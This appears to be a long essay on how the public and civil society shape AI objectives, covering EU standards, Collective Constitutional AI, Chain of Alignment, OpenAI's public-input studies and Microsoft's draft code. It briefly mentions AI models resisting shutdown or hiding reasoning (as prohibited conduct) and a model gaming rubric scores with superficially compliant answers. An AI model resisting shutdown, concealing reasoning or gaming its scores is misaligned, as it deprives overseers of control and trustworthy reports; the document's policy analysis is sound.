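Some decisions about an AI system's objectives are made in technical standards that few claimants have heard of. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", and these standards are supposed to help them judge what counts as acceptable. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. The people who write the standard therefore have some influence over how many honest applicants a benefit office may wrongly flag.

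CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, gave this work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Most members join through national standards bodies, which hold the votes. EU law gives a few organisations, including the trade union confederation ETUC and the consumer group ANEC, funding and a seat without a vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half the committee's members came from companies or consultancies and about a tenth from civil society.

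Taking part in the standards committee's work means years of meetings and line-by-line comments on drafts, all in specialised vocabulary. A 2023 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the time, cost and obscure procedure kept civil society groups away. The committee also missed the European Commission's spring 2025 target date for the standards, so groups that had budgeted for two years of work had to find money for more. A large company can give the work to one engineer, but a charity with a single policy officer would have to drop other work to do it.

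These groups can propose wording, but their influence is difficult to judge because the committee's working drafts and comments are largely confidential and outsiders can't trace a clause to whoever suggested it. The Commission's original request told the standards bodies to address risks to fundamental rights and to involve civil society. Representatives can cite that request in a drafting dispute, though they didn't write it. A claimants' group with a point about false positives would do better to brief ETUC or ANEC than to apply for a committee seat.

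### Learning the science oneself

*Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how AIDS activists in the United States dealt with researchers directly, without an expert to interpret for them. ACT UP began in New York in 1987, and few members of its treatment committee had any scientific training. A retired chemist helped to teach them. They learned the vocabulary, read trial protocols and argued with researchers until the researchers took them seriously.

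The activists' strongest objections combined new technical knowledge with what they already knew as patients. Many trials barred participants from taking other medicines or gave some of them a placebo, because researchers wanted clean comparisons. The activists knew that people who expected to die were secretly breaking the rules by taking other drugs, sharing pills and having capsules analysed to find out whether they contained the drug. A trial that looked rigorous could therefore produce muddled results, and looser rules that patients would follow might produce better ones. Some of the statisticians agreed.

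The activists helped bring about broader entry criteria for trials and a "parallel track" that let people who couldn't join a trial get experimental drugs. They also won seats on the committees of the federal trials network. No intermediary in the AI cases has gained a comparable role in the design of a system.

The activists who learned the science lost some of their ties to other patients. Those with the time and confidence to master it were mostly white, educated gay men, and other members complained that the needs of women and drug users came second. Some proposed a moratorium on meetings with officials. In 1992 many of the leading treatment experts left to form a separate organisation, the Treatment Action Group. Two years later it urged regulators not to rush a new drug, saquinavir, to market without a larger trial. Activists had once marched against such delays, and other AIDS groups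 were furious. The group had a reasonable argument, because earlier approvals had left patients unsure which drugs worked.

Another reason this route would be harder for benefit claimants is that they have less to bargain with than AIDS patients did. Researchers needed the patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, but a welfare office already has its claimants' data and doesn't need their cooperation to score them.

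### Speaking for other people

An expert who translates a grievance can also distort it. La Quadrature says publicly that CNAF's algorithm "deliberately targets" the most precarious people. It also explains that low-income claimants score highly because complicated benefits produce more errors, which could happen without anyone intending it. The group answers that managers knew about this pattern before they built the system and went ahead, but that supports a charge of indifference better than one of deliberate targeting. A claimant who repeats the phrase at a meeting has to defend it, and she would find the odds ratios easier to defend.

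A group's dependence on a system's owner can be harder to spot than exaggeration. METR printed its access terms at the top of its review, and any group that works with a developer should do the same. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations with AI companies, faces similar questions about whose invitation it depends on. Groups that work without the owner's cooperation avoid this problem but may get redacted documents and no data, as Amnesty did in Denmark. Neither approach is clearly better, but a claimant can at least ask what the group would lose by publishing a finding the owner disliked.

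Experts also tend to choose the kind of challenge that suits their skills. The French coalition wants the court to ban the scoring system, but a claimant whose benefit is being reduced to repay an old debt may care more about stopping the deductions. Changer de Cap, which first raised the alarm about the system, also helps claimants directly. With a housing charity and Amnesty's French foundation, it runs Espace de droits, a website with games, plain guides to the benefit algorithms, and tools for lodging appeals and requesting explanations. Organisations of single mothers and unemployed people are also among the plaintiffs, although being named on a brief doesn't show how much any of them influenced it.

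Finally, an organisation may want people mainly as examples. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe participation as a ladder on which people first need enough information to decide, then a real chance to refuse, before they can shape the result. They cite a review which found that many participatory projects had tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

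In its Danish investigation, Amnesty's lab struggled to find anyone willing to talk, as many people feared that the authorities would punish them for taking part. It recruited through a disability organisation and a group that works with migrants, held two focus groups, and interviewed officials and claimants in 34 interviews. Amnesty says that it put these people's experience ahead of the technical analysis. One of them compared being investigated to sitting at the end of a gun. That comparison has since been repeated well beyond the original conversation, so anyone asked for a story like that should agree beforehand on who may quote it and the deadline for withdrawing it.

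## Asking the public for principles

The people Amnesty interviewed in Denmark described what an investigation felt like, and experts decided how to use their accounts. In public input processes, people are instead asked for the rules a chatbot should follow. They propose principles, vote on other people's proposals or comment on a company's draft. To propose a principle, they only need to say in a sentence how the system should behave. Training a model on that sentence takes engineering knowledge, so the developer's staff do this afterwards.

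### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, trained a language model on principles collected from Americans. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, it was the first model that developers had fine-tuned on collective input from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers posted 21 sample statements, seven of them from Anthropic's existing rules, and each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 votes each, although the paper gives the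 average as 34.

The organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilot runs without this filter had attracted spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but hearing of a product is a much lower bar than reading about and discussing it. The filter required no technical skill, but it probably excluded many people who encounter AI only when an office writes to say that a computer has flagged them.

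Staff then cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and unintelligible statements, rewording a statement where that could save it. They also removed proposals that they thought training could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Training a 2023 chatbot on new principles would not have enabled it to contact the police. But AI agents can now send email, and people disagree strongly about whether an agent should report its own user. The staff's technical judgement about feasibility had therefore removed a political question from consideration.

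To choose among the 275, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted, and gave each statement a score:

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

Suppose group A contains three-quarters of the voters and group B the rest. A statement with 98% support in A and 70% in B has 91% support overall and scores 0.69. A statement with 90% support in A and 85% in B has slightly less support overall, 89%, but scores 0.77. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. The formula therefore gives a minority some protection against being outvoted.

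Staff took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched the number largely because they expected training to work better on a text of similar length and density. If the company's constitution had been longer, they would have included more of the public's ideas.

The measure protects people who vote alike on many subjects but may have little else in common. Disabled people, for example, would count as a group only if their votes clustered. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the results by demographic group, partly for privacy, so the paper doesn't show whether a principle was unpopular with the people it most affected.

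Selecting statements by consensus also removes the hardest questions. One sample statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached consensus, so the model had no guidance on a conflict that users are bound to raise.

### How three statements became one principle

Three participants' statements about disability show how much staff did between the vote and the training.

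| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participants wrote that AI should be "accessible for people with disabilities", that it should be "adaptable, accessible and flexible", and that it should be "understanding" | Public |
| Moderation | Staff accepted the statements as relevant and clear | Staff |
| Vote | Participants agreed, disagreed or passed | Public |
| Selection | Staff set the cut-off, and the statements scored above it | Staff, using the public's votes |
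| Merging | Staff combined the three into one sentence | Staff |
| Rewriting | Staff replaced "AI should be" with an instruction to choose the response that is "most" understanding, adaptable, accessible and flexible | Staff |
| Training | A model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted the principle better | Model |

The merging may have changed what participants meant, even though staff added hardly any words of their own and three people did the merging independently before settling their differences. Someone who asks for AI to be "accessible" may want an app that works with a screen reader. The finished principle can only be used to choose between written answers, so it might lead to plainer sentences but can't make an app work with a screen reader. Participants were well placed to point this out, but the process had no second vote on the final wording.

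Other principles lost their context in the same way, including one to choose the "least scary" response. The people who agreed with it were perhaps thinking of menacing machines, but the finished model declined when the researchers asked it for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's text wrote the story. The researchers did not weight the principles by importance, so "least scary" counted as much as the principle against torture and slavery.

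The paper includes the merging decisions, which makes these steps unusually easy to check, but the record has at least one gap. The row for the principle on accepting people of different races, ages and religions lists two unrelated statements about asking users for clarification, so readers can't see what participants originally wrote.

### What the public's version changed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* compares the 75 public principles with the company's 58. About half the concepts overlap. The public principles emphasise objectivity and accessibility more, and more often describe behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

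The parent of the fourteen-year-old would like parts of both texts. The public's text includes principles for discouraging self-harm and promoting good mental health. Only Anthropic's includes principles that answers should be unobjectionable if shared with children and that the model should not offer medical advice. A thousand adults each voted on a few dozen statements, and no rule about children made the public's final list, so a broad sample doesn't guarantee that somebody will raise a particular family's problem.

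To test the constitution's effect, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability.

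This is good evidence that a text written largely by the public can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. We can't tell from it whether the disability principle caused the improvement on disability, because the researchers replaced the whole constitution. They also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The model trained on Anthropic's text scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant.

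On political questions, the public's model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of the opinions of Americans at every point from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and such a chatbot won't answer political questions much as they would themselves.

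### Chain of Alignment

Some of the public's principles are so vague that whoever applies them has to decide what they mean. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, single out the instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". A model that follows it must determine which qualities are good, so the public loses control of what it was supposed to decide.

Asking people to vote on precise rules has a different drawback, which is that each vote mixes what the voter wants with a prediction about what will work. Konya and colleagues illustrate this with a woman called Alice, who wants a chatbot to keep a user in a health crisis alive and prefers whichever answers she expects to do that. Since she has no medical training, her expectations may be wrong. Two people who want the same outcome can also vote differently because they predict differently.

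Their solution is to let the public set objectives and experts write the rules. They tried it on mental health conversations, which they divided into general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations.

About 300 Americans discussed the subject online and produced more than 1,000 statements proposing outcomes to seek, outcomes to avoid and values to respect. Only about ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted how the rest would have voted. GPT-4 condensed the statements predicted to have broad support into draft objectives, which about seven mental health experts revised in a workshop. Another group of about 300 people then voted on the revised text. An objective was kept if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the demographic group that supported it least. The second vote improved on the 2023 process because it let the public reject changes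 that the software and the experts had made to its statements.

Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, with a margin of error of 2 points, and was at least 92% in every group. An earlier process of this kind produced a complete mental health policy that 76% of Americans supported. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the higher figure. People may also agree more readily with aims than with policies because aims commit them to less. The study's participants were unusually keen on AI, with 29% more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10% in a national survey.

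The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each type of conversation, starting partly from GPT-4's suggestions. They then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. If four out of six experts thought a rule would help and one thought it would hurt, it scored 4/6 − 1/6 = 0.5 on that objective. The average across the objectives became the rule's weight. To score a chatbot's answer, another model rated how well the answer followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the researchers took the weighted average. If an answer fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, its score is

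(0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1)) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5.

Konya and colleagues compared these scores with experts' judgements of 65 answers and found a correlation of 0.84. Given one answer that the experts considered in line with the objectives and one that they didn't, the first would score higher about 96% of the time. Removing the elaborate weights lowered the correlation only to 0.83.

The test covered only 65 answers, and no members of the public rated them. The figures show that the rules reproduce expert judgement, which is useful because experts are scarce and a model can grade thousands of answers. But no one has tested whether the public would recognise its objectives in the highest-scoring answers. The researchers measured how well answers followed the rules but did not train a chatbot on them. The 2023 project did change a model, but it did not measure adherence.

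The division of labour can also leave value judgements to the rules. One objective for non-urgent conversations is that the user "feels validated and reassured", and a matching rule tells the chatbot to highlight the user's strengths and positive actions. Suppose the fourteen-year-old writes proudly that she has skipped lunch all week. The experts surely didn't intend the chatbot to congratulate her, and other objectives conflict with doing so. But somebody has to decide when a chatbot should stop reassuring a person and start disagreeing with her, and under this design that decision is made in the rules, which her mother can't vote on. The chatbot would also have to classify the conversation as non-urgent or high-risk before applying the right rules, and Konya and colleagues did not test how accurately a model does this.

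The experts' support for their own rules was also a poor guide to how well those rules tracked the quality of answers. The correlation was weakly negative, averaging −0.17. With so little data this may be chance, but it is a reason to test expert rules rather than trust them.

### What developers did with the results

OpenAI took up the idea in May 2023, when it offered ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The projects it funded included Konya's earlier work on turning public discussions into chatbot policies. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions. The grants led it to set up a team in early 2024 to develop ways of collecting public input, before they had led to any new rule. Its 2025 survey on the Model Spec led to some changes in the text.

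Meta held a forum on chatbots in 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts before they answered a survey. Most accepted human-like chatbots as long as users know they are talking to AI. Participants had far more opportunity to think and argue than Polis users do, but they answered Meta's questions rather than writing rules, and Meta treated the results as advice.

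CIP hoped in 2023 that developers would build processes like its own into their foundation models. It has since run Global Dialogues, a series of surveys of people in dozens of countries, and opened Weval, a site where community groups can write tests for AI models. Developers can use or ignore this material. The tests may be more useful to outsiders than the surveys, since a group can publish a model's poor result even if the developer objects.

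In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from its public input research, to the constitution for Claude 3. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it did not describe a public vote.

### Microsoft's consultation

Microsoft chose a more traditional method and asked for comments on a draft. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice*, published on 14 September 2026, opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the company's MAI models, which it develops in-house. Parents and tenants' associations can comment, as can law firms.

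Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It forbids models to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or to carry out offensive cyber operations. It also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft says the overriding objective behind the whole text is that humans must keep meaningful control over AI.

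Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft. The company promised a revised version towards the end of 2026, which would guide its model development from 2027. Outsiders' comments could therefore affect commercial models before training starts, whereas participants in the 2023 experiment shaped a research model.

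But commenting on a finished draft is harder than taking part in Polis was, because people need to read well enough to find the relevant passage in 37 pages and work out what it would permit. Suggesting a change to one prohibition is also much easier than arguing that the code should have a different overriding objective. The parent would probably do best to quote one passage, attach the conversation it fails to prevent, and propose a replacement sentence.

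Microsoft's promise covers the document but not the comments, so the company could keep it without accepting any suggestions. Unlike the home care claimants in Arkansas, a person whose comment Microsoft ignores cannot take the matter to court.

### Participation without power

Critics of such exercises expected this. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make a system look legitimate. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues similarly argued in *Power to the People?* (2022) that organisations can co-opt participation and that including people does not in itself give them influence.

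The record supports them on who had control. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft all kept the final decision, and in the best-documented case staff also decided which proposals reached the vote and how many could pass. Huang and colleagues are fairly candid about this. They acknowledge the responsibility that comes with invoking democratic legitimacy, and they do not claim that their participants represent the will of the American public. CIP made the bolder claim that members of the public had "intentionally directed the behavior" of a model, when "influenced" would have been more accurate.

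The public's text measurably changed the research model, and Anthropic adopted a rule for Claude that began with three people's sentences about disability, so the charge that nothing changes is harder to defend. But Anthropic had no obvious reason to resist that rule. The public's power would be easiest to see in a disagreement, and none of these processes produced a clear case in which the public made a developer accept a rule the developer opposed.

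Developers have a legitimate reason to want a veto. One of the 75 public principles favours answers most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter". Taken literally, it would make the chatbot give the fourteen-year-old whatever dieting advice she asked for. It passed the same consensus test as the others, so a company that had promised to follow every result would have had to train on it.

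In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue instead that a general-purpose model is too remote from any particular setting for people to have much meaningful say in it. They recommend moving participation closer to specific fields of use. Many of the 75 principles are bland, which fits that argument. Chain of Alignment came closer to this approach by focusing on mental health, but it recruited a cross-section of the public and a handful of professionals. Neither group was chosen for having lived with an eating disorder, and people who have could probably say more precisely where reassurance becomes harmful.

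A company that keeps its veto can still give reasons for using it. Huang and colleagues came closest to doing this, by releasing the anonymised votes and listing examples of statements they rejected, with their reasons. An outsider can therefore object to a particular decision, such as dropping the proposal about reporting illegal activity, and needs no engineering knowledge to ask whether the reason given in 2023 still holds.

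## Asking the public to judge answers and write reward criteria

Most people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a rule for answers. The mother of the fourteen-year-old may not know what principle she wants a chatbot to follow, but she could probably rank four replies to her daughter's question and explain her ranking. Some public input processes therefore show people example answers but not the rules. The developer's researchers, usually with the help of AI models, then turn the judgements into rules or scores.

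Ranking answers demands less of people than commenting on Microsoft's 37-page draft, because they only need to know the situation. But a ranking fits many different rules. If the mother puts the most cautious reply first, she may want the chatbot to be cautious with children, with dieting or with everybody, and someone at the company has to decide which.

### Four answers to rank

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. In earlier pilots with about as many people, OpenAI had asked participants to review proposed rules as well as the model's behaviour, but this time they saw only prompts and answers.

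Each person worked through 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions on how a chatbot should respond, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants also scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

OpenAI chose the prompts, and therefore the subjects people could object to. It picked situations in which the best response is a matter of opinion. The tenant who lost her repair records to an AI agent would have had little chance to raise her complaint by ranking these answers. OpenAI added the rule on side effects to the Spec only in September 2025, after the study, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

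### Comparing people with the rulebook

To find out where participants disagreed with its rules, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. When the Ranker ran on GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

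OpenAI's conclusion that people "largely agree with the Spec" goes a little too far. No participant read the Spec; they agreed with how one AI model, the Ranker, applied it. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the text. The Ranker may sometimes have matched people's judgments because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Spec required. A simple control would have been to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec, but OpenAI reported no such comparison. If the model still agreed with people 75% of the time, the text would account for only 5 of the 80 percentage points of agreement.

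The Spec is also vague enough that two careful readers could rank the same answers differently. According to one sentence, the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. If a user asks for the case against vaccines, a one-sided essay and an essay that includes the opposing evidence might each comply with that sentence.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with one another for later research. A minority objection was therefore unlikely to become a proposal, even if there were good reasons for it.

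### From a disagreement to a proposed rule

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest gaps into edits to the Spec.

One was fully automated. A reasoning model studied cases where people and the Ranker disagreed, along with people's explanations, and proposed new wording. The Ranker then used the new wording to rank the same answers again, and the edit was kept if the new rankings were closer to people's. Suppose most participants liked an answer that contained a campaign speech, but the Ranker put that answer last because it interpreted the rule on political content narrowly. The reasoning model might propose adding "whatever the candidate or party". If the answer then ranked first, the edit would count as a success.

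An edit that passes this test has changed how one AI model ranks answers. The test doesn't measure whether people would read the new sentence the same way, and OpenAI warns that a different underlying model could give different results.

In the other approach, a researcher read the participants' responses as a whole and drafted the edits. A model then checked whether people's written explanations supported, contradicted or didn't address the intent of each edit. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The mother of a girl who is eating very little would want somebody to catch that kind of signal, but no researcher can read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

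OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants in either case. It concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that it could only be sure by going back and asking them. Chain of Alignment had done this a year earlier by holding a second vote on the revised text.

### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

Internal reviewers then assessed the proposals, weighing participants' preferences against OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the survey could not reveal, such as a permissive rule making mass manipulation easier.

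| What many participants wanted | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | It clarified what the rule already intended |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Acceptable in principle, but safeguards need more research and product work |

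The adopted change appears in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign. The earlier wording had allowed general persuasive content, which left some doubt about whether a speech for a named candidate was allowed. OpenAI classed proposals as changes of principle if people wanted something its principles didn't already imply. It classed the rest as clarifications, which a company can accept without giving up much.

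OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy, and the rule against tailored persuasion is at root level, the highest. The public therefore had the most influence over the defaults. That influence matters because many people never change them. But people can often switch off a default they dislike, whereas they can only ask the company to change a hard rule.

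OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. In one example from its Model Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. A personal argument might serve him well, and someone ranking the answers could reasonably put it first. But a campaign could pose as the father to get propaganda aimed at men like him, then do the same for every other kind of voter. People who judge one conversation at a time have no reason to consider harm that comes from millions of conversations. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out.

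The procedure is harder to defend than the decision. OpenAI explains that participants judged behaviour in isolation, for example by considering erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. But the study's designers could have described those risks and asked participants to rank the answers again. They didn't, so nobody knows whether participants would have kept their view after hearing the company's reasons.

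Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed the adult option and had set no launch date. For the people who asked for the option, this delay has much the same effect as a refusal.

Participants may have influenced more of the text than the table shows. The September 2025 release notes credit public input with "several other improvements" but don't list them. The same update also renamed the top level of authority, added rules for agents and changed how models refuse requests, so comparing the old and new text won't show which edits came from participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said in March 2026 that the company was still investing in this kind of feedback. The release notes for the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't mention any such feedback.

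### Criteria from the crowd

The participants' criteria were closer to the workings of training than their rankings were. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these criteria in *CoVal*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, in January. The cleaned dataset contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that an answer should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid it, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could then write and rate their own criteria.

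Criteria show disagreements that a ranking doesn't, because two people could rank the same answer first for opposite reasons. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn the manager about legal penalties, but some criteria called for a clear moral objection to discrimination, while another called for a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds.

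The rated criteria for each prompt amount to a rubric, but Hitzig and colleagues recommend them mainly for diagnosis and research, and did not report training a model on them. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to write long answers that meet the criteria only superficially. For example, the criteria for a question about universal basic income include the history of the idea, statistics, foreign examples, arguments on both sides and a discussion of work incentives. An answer that met them all would be longer than most people want to read.

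### How the scoring works

Each criterion that an answer meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest total any answer could achieve:

score = sum of (mean rating × ⁴√raters) for the criteria met ÷ highest achievable sum.

Here is an invented set of criteria for the fourteen-year-old's question.

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
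|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate information about nutrition | +8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Suggests talking to an adult or a doctor | +5 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Scolds the user | −6 | 16 | −6 × 2 = −12 |

The best possible answer meets the first two criteria and avoids the third, for a total of 21. An answer that meets only the accuracy criterion scores 16/21, or 0.76. If it also scolds the girl, it scores (16 − 12)/21, or 0.19.

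The formula gives little weight to the second criterion, which the mother wrote, so an answer that never mentions an adult or a doctor still gets 0.76. The weight is low because participants didn't see one another's additions, and only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. The other participants may have agreed with her, but nobody asked them. If sixteen people had rated her criterion and given it the same average of +5, it would contribute 10 instead of 5, and an answer that didn't meet it would drop to 16/26, or 0.62.

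The fourth root preserves some of her criterion's influence. If the weights had risen in direct proportion to the number of raters, her criterion would have been worth 5 points out of 133, or about 4%, instead of 5 out of 21, or about 24%. But most prompts have far more than three criteria. The average is 15.4, which would mean six ready-made criteria and about nine written by participants. If the six were worth 16 points each and the nine were worth 5 each, the total would be 141, and her criterion would again make up less than 4% of it.

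The formula can't distinguish an eccentric demand from an important point that only one person knew enough to make. A second round of ratings on the new criteria could. It would cost more, but participants would need no new skills.

### Do the scores match what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. They used 140 of the prompts and had people rank three answers to each: the original crowd's favourite, a version rewritten by a model to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten by the model to be generally clearer and more helpful.

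When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, putting 75% of pairs in the same order with the full set of criteria and 76% with a reduced set. Scores can match the crowd more often than they match individuals because averaging removes individual tastes. If 62 people in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, a score that puts A first matches the crowd's ranking even though 38 people disagree with it.

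The scores fairly summarize what this crowd liked, but they are a poor guide to what any one person wants. They are least reliable when two answers score nearly the same, which will often happen when a developer compares two good versions of a model.

The scores did worse on the answers that participants had originally ranked, putting only 61% of pairs in the crowd's order, or 58% with the reduced set. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies, because the original answers covered a wider range of scores. But they also found that larger gaps in score make predictions more reliable, so the wider range should have helped. The follow-up may have been an easier test. All three of its answers came from the same favourite, and one had been rewritten to meet the criteria. The original four represented different opinions, and people may have ranked them for reasons that nobody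 wrote down.

The Model Spec Ranker's 80% also looks surprisingly high beside these figures, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI may have calculated it differently. People's own criteria should predict their rankings at least as well as a model applying a document they had never seen. The gap is some reason to suspect that the Ranker's general training contributed to its success.

OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals for the Spec, but it presumably could have. More than two-thirds of the participants came back to rank answers in the follow-up study, and reading the proposals would have added only a few sentences.

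### What cleaning and shortening remove

Before scores were calculated, language models filtered what participants had written. They removed comments such as "+1" and "I like this", criteria unrelated to the prompt, and criteria that were unclear or self-contradictory. One rejected item told the chatbot to "be neutral and take a position on one side". Taken literally, that is impossible, but the participant may have wanted a fair summary followed by a recommendation, which is a sensible request. A human reviewer could have asked what the participant meant. People who write clumsily are the most likely to lose a good point this way, although Hitzig and colleagues did keep ungrammatical criteria that were clear enough to use.

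CoVal-core, a reduced version, has four criteria for about 95% of prompts and two or three for the rest. Models reworded the criteria so that all had positive weights. For example, a negative rating for hinting that poorer people are lazy became an instruction not to imply it. The models then merged overlapping criteria and selected the highest-rated ones that were compatible with one another. People reviewed the results.

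For the manager who doesn't want to hire women, the full list includes both the moral objection and the neutral tone. The reduced list omits both, so it no longer shows the disagreement over whether a chatbot should condemn the manager. Merging also changed the meaning of another criterion. Under the full list, the chatbot should avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes, but under the reduced list it should challenge them. An answer that ignored the manager's remark about women would therefore meet only the original criterion.

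Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. It predicts about as well as the full list, but that test compares scores with an average ranking, which also hides disagreement. The full list, which they also released, is a better starting point for anyone who wants to argue for a minority's view.

An outsider can use the short list to test whether a disputed criterion changes the result. Hitzig and colleagues suggest removing the criterion and comparing the scores again. In another prompt, a parent asks for help in talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One version of GPT-5 met two of the four criteria and another met all four, so they scored 0.5 and 1. The first version lost points because it didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love and didn't provide a script for the conversation. Some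 people may think that a chatbot shouldn't tell parents what to feel. Without the criterion about unconditional love, the scores are 2 out of 3 and 3 out of 3, so the second version still wins. If the criterion about the script is also removed, the two versions tie.

Judging answers against written criteria takes no engineering knowledge and very little arithmetic, and it encourages people to read the criteria closely. One list requires the chatbot to avoid expressing personal opinions and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would call the second requirement an opinion, while many other people would call it basic respect. The list was produced by models and reviewers, and including both criteria as compatible in effect favored the latter view.

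### Writing criteria for an AI judge

People who write criteria in a survey can't see how a model will apply them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a development team that tried to explain this to its experts. Szymanski spent twelve weeks with three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team wanted an AI model to judge the chatbot's answers and asked the university's teaching consultants to improve the judge's criteria. One developer guessed that the criteria would rate six out of ten without the consultants and nine with them.

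The team held three 90-minute workshops with two paid experts and explained the project and how an AI judge would use the criteria. The experts then revised a draft of the criteria, compared the judge's scores with their own opinions, and tried out the chatbot. They knew a lot about teaching but kept losing track of the task. They tended to think about how the chatbot should behave instead of whether the criteria described good behaviour. One said it took a while to work out "what we were actually doing". Their understanding improved when they saw sample scores with the judge's explanations.

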